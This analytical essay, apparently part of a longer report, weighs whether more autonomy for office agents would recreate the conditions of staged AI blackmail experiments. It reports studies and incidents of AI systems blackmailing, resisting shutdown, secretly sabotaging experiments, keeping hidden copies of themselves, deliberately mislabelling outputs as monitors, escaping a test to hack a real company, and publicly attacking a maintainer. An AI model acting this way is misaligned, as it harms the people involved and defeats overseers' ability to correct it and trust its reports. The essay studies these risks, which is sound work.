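The forecasts most relevant to the blackmail dispute concern how much autonomy agents are granted, and they are the least tested. Gartner's 15% forecast has no workable measure. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people providing oversight. That forecast has a clear date, but its wording covers both an agent whose manager approves every outgoing message and one whose manager reads a weekly summary.

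## Whether more autonomy would recreate the conditions of the experiments

If the boldest forecasts came true, within a few years most office agents would read their colleagues' mail and send messages without anyone's approval. Two conditions of the blackmail scenario, freedom from review and access to sensitive information, would then be common. But no forecast covers the scenario's other requirements: a threat to the agent's operation, leverage over a particular person and no honest way to avert the threat.

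In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents that had both freedom and access in a live laboratory. The agents, built on OpenClaw, had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break them. The agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. One disabled its own email client to protect a secret that a stranger had asked it to keep.

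The main failures the researchers list don't include blackmail or resistance to replacement. The agents rarely used their freedom, and even one told to act autonomously kept asking for detailed directions. The study was meant to find weaknesses rather than measure how common they are, and two weeks with a handful of agents would be very unlikely to reveal a rare behaviour. Still, many of its failures came from too much obedience, which is nearly the opposite of what the blackmail scenario involves.

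### When replacement counts as a threat

Bengio is right that every AI system eventually gets replaced, but replacement alone doesn't recreate the conditions of the experiments. The agent also has to find out, recognise that it is the one being replaced, and treat this as something to prevent. In Anthropic's experiment, internal emails announced that the agent would be decommissioned that same day, and in the desktop demonstration the agent had seven minutes left. A real company that changes the model behind its office agent may never mention the change in an email the agent can read. Many agents also run for a single task and stop long before anyone replaces them.

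More autonomy would indirectly make an agent more likely to learn that it will be replaced. An agent that reads all of a firm's mail is more likely to see a message about its successor, and one that runs for months is more likely to still be active when such a message arrives. Forecasts of how much access agents will have are therefore weak evidence about whether agents will learn of their replacement, but they don't show how agents will respond.

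The usual reason to expect resistance to shutdown is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains that an agent can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, even if the agent has no wish to live. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals. If one of them is respect for what people want, it could outweigh the value of staying on.

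Experiments on shutdown give some support to each side. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had 13 models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that three leading models stopped resisting when Google DeepMind researchers explained that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. But Chin reports that Palisade found that models resisted more when they learned they would never run again.

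A model may treat an explained shutdown as part of its job and an unexplained one as a fault to work around. But the explanation can't be the only factor. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when Anthropic tested the threat of replacement without a goal conflict, with emails that described the new model as better-performing and having the same priorities. Whether a model treats replacement as a threat seems to depend on the model and on details of the situation that nobody has measured in real offices.

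Bengio expects the problem to grow with capability. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his argument that AI systems could develop their own "preservation goals". He told a World Economic Forum podcast that the problems researchers now see come from AI systems having goals that nobody gave them. If he is right, wording an agent's task carefully would offer little protection, because the problems would come from goals its user didn't assign.

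### Leverage and an honest way out

Most of the secrets in a company's mail would be useless to an agent trying to avoid replacement. It could not use an affair in the accounts department to change a decision made in IT. The experimenters gave one person, Kyle Johnson, both a secret to hide and the power to cancel the shutdown, and the agent found out about both in time to act. Access to company mail makes this coincidence more likely, but nobody knows how likely it is to begin with.

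More autonomy could make an honest way out easier or harder to find. An agent that can write to anyone can send its objections even to the chief executive. Anthropic noted that real agents would often have many actions open to them, and that the models generally preferred ethical ones when they were available. But an ethical option helps only if the model expects it to work. In the desktop demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options, including a polite email asking Johnson to discuss the situation. It judged the email unlikely to succeed and too slow for the time it had left.

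### Expected cases, with invented numbers

The earlier formula for the expected number of coercion cases, $N \times q \times p$, also works with agent runs instead of deployments. With invented values of one billion runs a year ($N$), a one-in-a-million chance that the conditions meet in a run ($q$) and a 1% chance of coercion when they do ($p$), this gives

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.01 = 10$$

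cases a year. The one in a million is itself a product of several chances, each of which assumes that the conditions above it in the table already hold.

| Condition | Invented chance | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the action first | 1 in 10 | Surveys, usage records, forecasts of autonomy |
| The agent can read sensitive information | 1 in 10 | The same, but rarely for the same agents |
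| It perceives a threat to its operation | 1 in 100 | Staged experiments only |
| It has leverage over someone who matters | 1 in 10 | None |
| It sees no acceptable alternative | 1 in 10 | None |

The table leaves out the assigned goal because every agent has one. Changing the values shows how much each kind of evidence can contribute.

| Change | Conditions meet | Coercion if they do | Expected cases |
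|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 |
| Ten times as many runs | 1 in a million | 1% | 100 |
| Half of runs unreviewed, half of those with sensitive access | 25 in a million | 1% | 250 |
| The same, with safer models | 25 in a million | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| Every run unreviewed and with sensitive access | 100 in a million | 1% | 1,000 |

Adoption forecasts help estimate the number of runs, and autonomy forecasts help estimate how often the first two conditions are met. With these values, complete autonomy and access could multiply the cases by at most a hundred. But if an agent perceived a threat once in 100,000 runs instead of once in 100, the cases would fall a thousandfold, and no forecast rules that out. Even with a perfectly accurate autonomy forecast, the number of cases would therefore be uncertain by a larger factor than autonomy could change it.

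The absence of known cases provides some evidence about the whole product. If ten cases were expected in a year and each run were independent, the chance of seeing none would be

$$e^{-10} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}$$

Either the true expected number is far below ten, or cases are going unnoticed or unreported. If the expected number were 0.1, the probability of a year without cases would be about 90%.

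Runs aren't really independent either, because millions of them use the same model. A 1% average rate of coercion could mean that one model in a hundred always resorts to it and the other 99 never do. Long periods would then pass without any cases, and a great many would follow one bad release. A year without cases in one generation of models is therefore only limited evidence about the next generation.

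### What training did to the blackmail rate

Developers can change $p$ without any change in how firms use agents, and Anthropic has evidently done so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters it had read about. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

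Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model turned down a similar temptation only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, did as well as the largest set of temptation examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

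Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, and The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. The mid-2025 models are therefore a poor guide to how current Claude models behave in this scenario. Multiplying a forecast for 2028 by the 96% from the original study would apply a rate measured on older models to a later generation.

A score of zero doesn't show that $p$ is zero. A hundred samples without blackmail, the number per setting in the original study, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In the invented example, the conditions occur together 1,000 times a year, so that rate would mean up to 30 cases a year. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, which makes their scores less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can suppress the tested behaviour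 without improving a model's conduct elsewhere. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5's low score may also be partly due to the model recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation. The suppression might disturb other things in the model too, so 7% isn't an estimate of its behaviour in real offices, but the increase is a good reason not to enter zero in the formula. These results also cover only Claude, while firms use agents from many developers.

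### Failures in simulated deployments

Lynch, who attributed the lack of real blackmail cases to agents' limited permissions, looked for other kinds of misconduct in a summer 2026 study with colleagues. The researchers invented situations in which an agent's failure would do harm, had an AI system called Petri play the people and tools around the agent, and read the transcripts. They tested 14 models from six developers. For most scenarios, they ran each model 20 times and had another model classify the results. They found four kinds of failure.

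| Failure | Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | A research agent objects to an AI training experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and ten other models in none |
| Assisting fraud | A company founder hides a payment to himself from investors | From 20 of 20 runs with altered records (DeepSeek V4) to none (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
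| Mislabelling | A model must label another model's refusal, knowing that the label will be used to train such refusals away | Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases |
| Coaching a whistleblower | An assistant finds that its company has misreported a safety result | Claude Opus 4.5 steered a hesitant employee towards disclosure; no rate measured |

The researchers adjusted the scenarios against particular models until they found failures, so these rates don't transfer to ordinary use and are a poor way to rank developers. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a failure rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment more often than any other model, and its outputs also mentioned most often that it might be in a test.

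The sabotage results weaken the idea that an agent misbehaves only when it has no honest option. Gemini could have refused to continue, but it interfered in secret because, according to its written reasoning, it expected the team to restart an experiment that it cancelled openly. Most of the other models that interfered told the team. The condition that matters may be that the agent expects an honest objection to fail, which is easier to meet than having no honest option.

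In two further runs, coercion and self-preservation occurred separately. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it backed up its memory in public and, when its operator objected, kept a secret copy. It tried to preserve itself without threatening anyone. In the other, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member. The model was obeying a person and faced no threat of replacement. More autonomy and access would also make this kind of blackmail easier, even if the agent had no interest in its own survival.

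Chin takes the four failures as a sign that training against blackmail leaves the underlying motive in place, so that it reappears in another form. This explanation fits the sabotage fairly well but not the fraud, in which models did what a dishonest user asked, and the whistleblowing case was about a public safety claim. So the study supports the more modest conclusion that a model can stop blackmailing and still act against its users or the public in other ways.

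The mislabelling result matters because firms are replacing some human review with checks by other AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the correct label would protect refusals instead of discouraging them. With stricter definitions, it fell to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to give a label. The researchers chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance. An automatic check on an ordinary office agent would seldom raise such issues, but an AI monitor biased in favour of an agent's objection could let the agent's misconduct through.

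### Breaches that began in tests

The most serious incident of 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that the company contacted the FBI about what looked like a sophisticated cyberattack, and that an agent running on OpenAI models had carried it out after escaping a cybersecurity test. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. People had set up the test, but nobody approved the attack. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, which is unrelated to avoiding replacement.

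Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of the evaluations dated back to April. Misconfiguration, not self-preservation, explains how the models reached real targets. The UK AI Security Institute's runs in which an agent pressured a software maintainer were also tests. Pressuring a person is closer to coercion than breaking into a system is, but a test run can't show how often agents would pressure people in ordinary use.

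Bengio's assessment of the evidence changed after the Hugging Face attack. In June 2025, he wrote in *How to Make AI Safe* that the known examples came from controlled experiments and had no major consequences. By September 2026, he considered the danger real, and *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) describes the cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, also treats the attack as a turning point and writes that the model went rogue "by its own reasoning".

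Bengio has a good case that the evidence no longer comes only from fictional companies, since the agents broke into a real one. The attack is much weaker evidence for the blackmail scenario, because it began in a test of hacking ability and the agents weren't trying to coerce anyone. But it does affect one condition of the experiments, the agent's access to sensitive information. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio warns of agents that can get through security barriers and enter any company. Such agents don't need a firm to grant them access, so forecasts of granted access could understate how much they will have.

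Thorstad's objection to drawing larger conclusions from the shutdown experiments partly applies here. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but he disputes the further conclusion that systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He points out that Palisade's maths test involved no significant harm, and that most of the 13 models tested gave little cause for concern. The breaches did cause harm, but they weren't resistance to shutdown. For a dispute about blackmail in offices, though, his concession is what matters, because an agent could ruin someone's career without causing anything close to an existential catastrophe.

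### Coercion in ordinary use

The closest documented case of coercion outside a test involved an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a change the agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him, reportedly to make him accept the change, so this was coercion without a self-preservation motive. It was working autonomously for its owner, and Lynch and colleagues mention no human check before publication. The standing instructions that OpenClaw users write for their agents may have contributed.

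Chin, writing after the summer 2026 study, notes that Anthropic had not observed the blackmail it staged in real use. The Rathbun case nevertheless suggests that coercion more generally can occur without all the conditions of the staged scenario. Nobody was about to replace the agent, a public attack doesn't require access to private mail, and the agent could have revised its contribution or accepted the rejection. The attack required only an unwelcome decision, a person to blame and somewhere to publish without approval.

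These circumstances are far more common than the ones Anthropic constructed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one run in ten is unreviewed and one in a hundred of those ends in a refusal by a named person. A billion runs would then include a million such refusals, and a 1% chance of coercion after each would produce 10,000 cases a year. The chance after an ordinary refusal is presumably far lower, since public attacks are hard to miss and this one became well known. But this estimate depends much more on how much autonomy agents are granted than the estimate for blackmail does, so forecasts of autonomy are more informative about cases like Rathbun's than about an agent resisting its own replacement.
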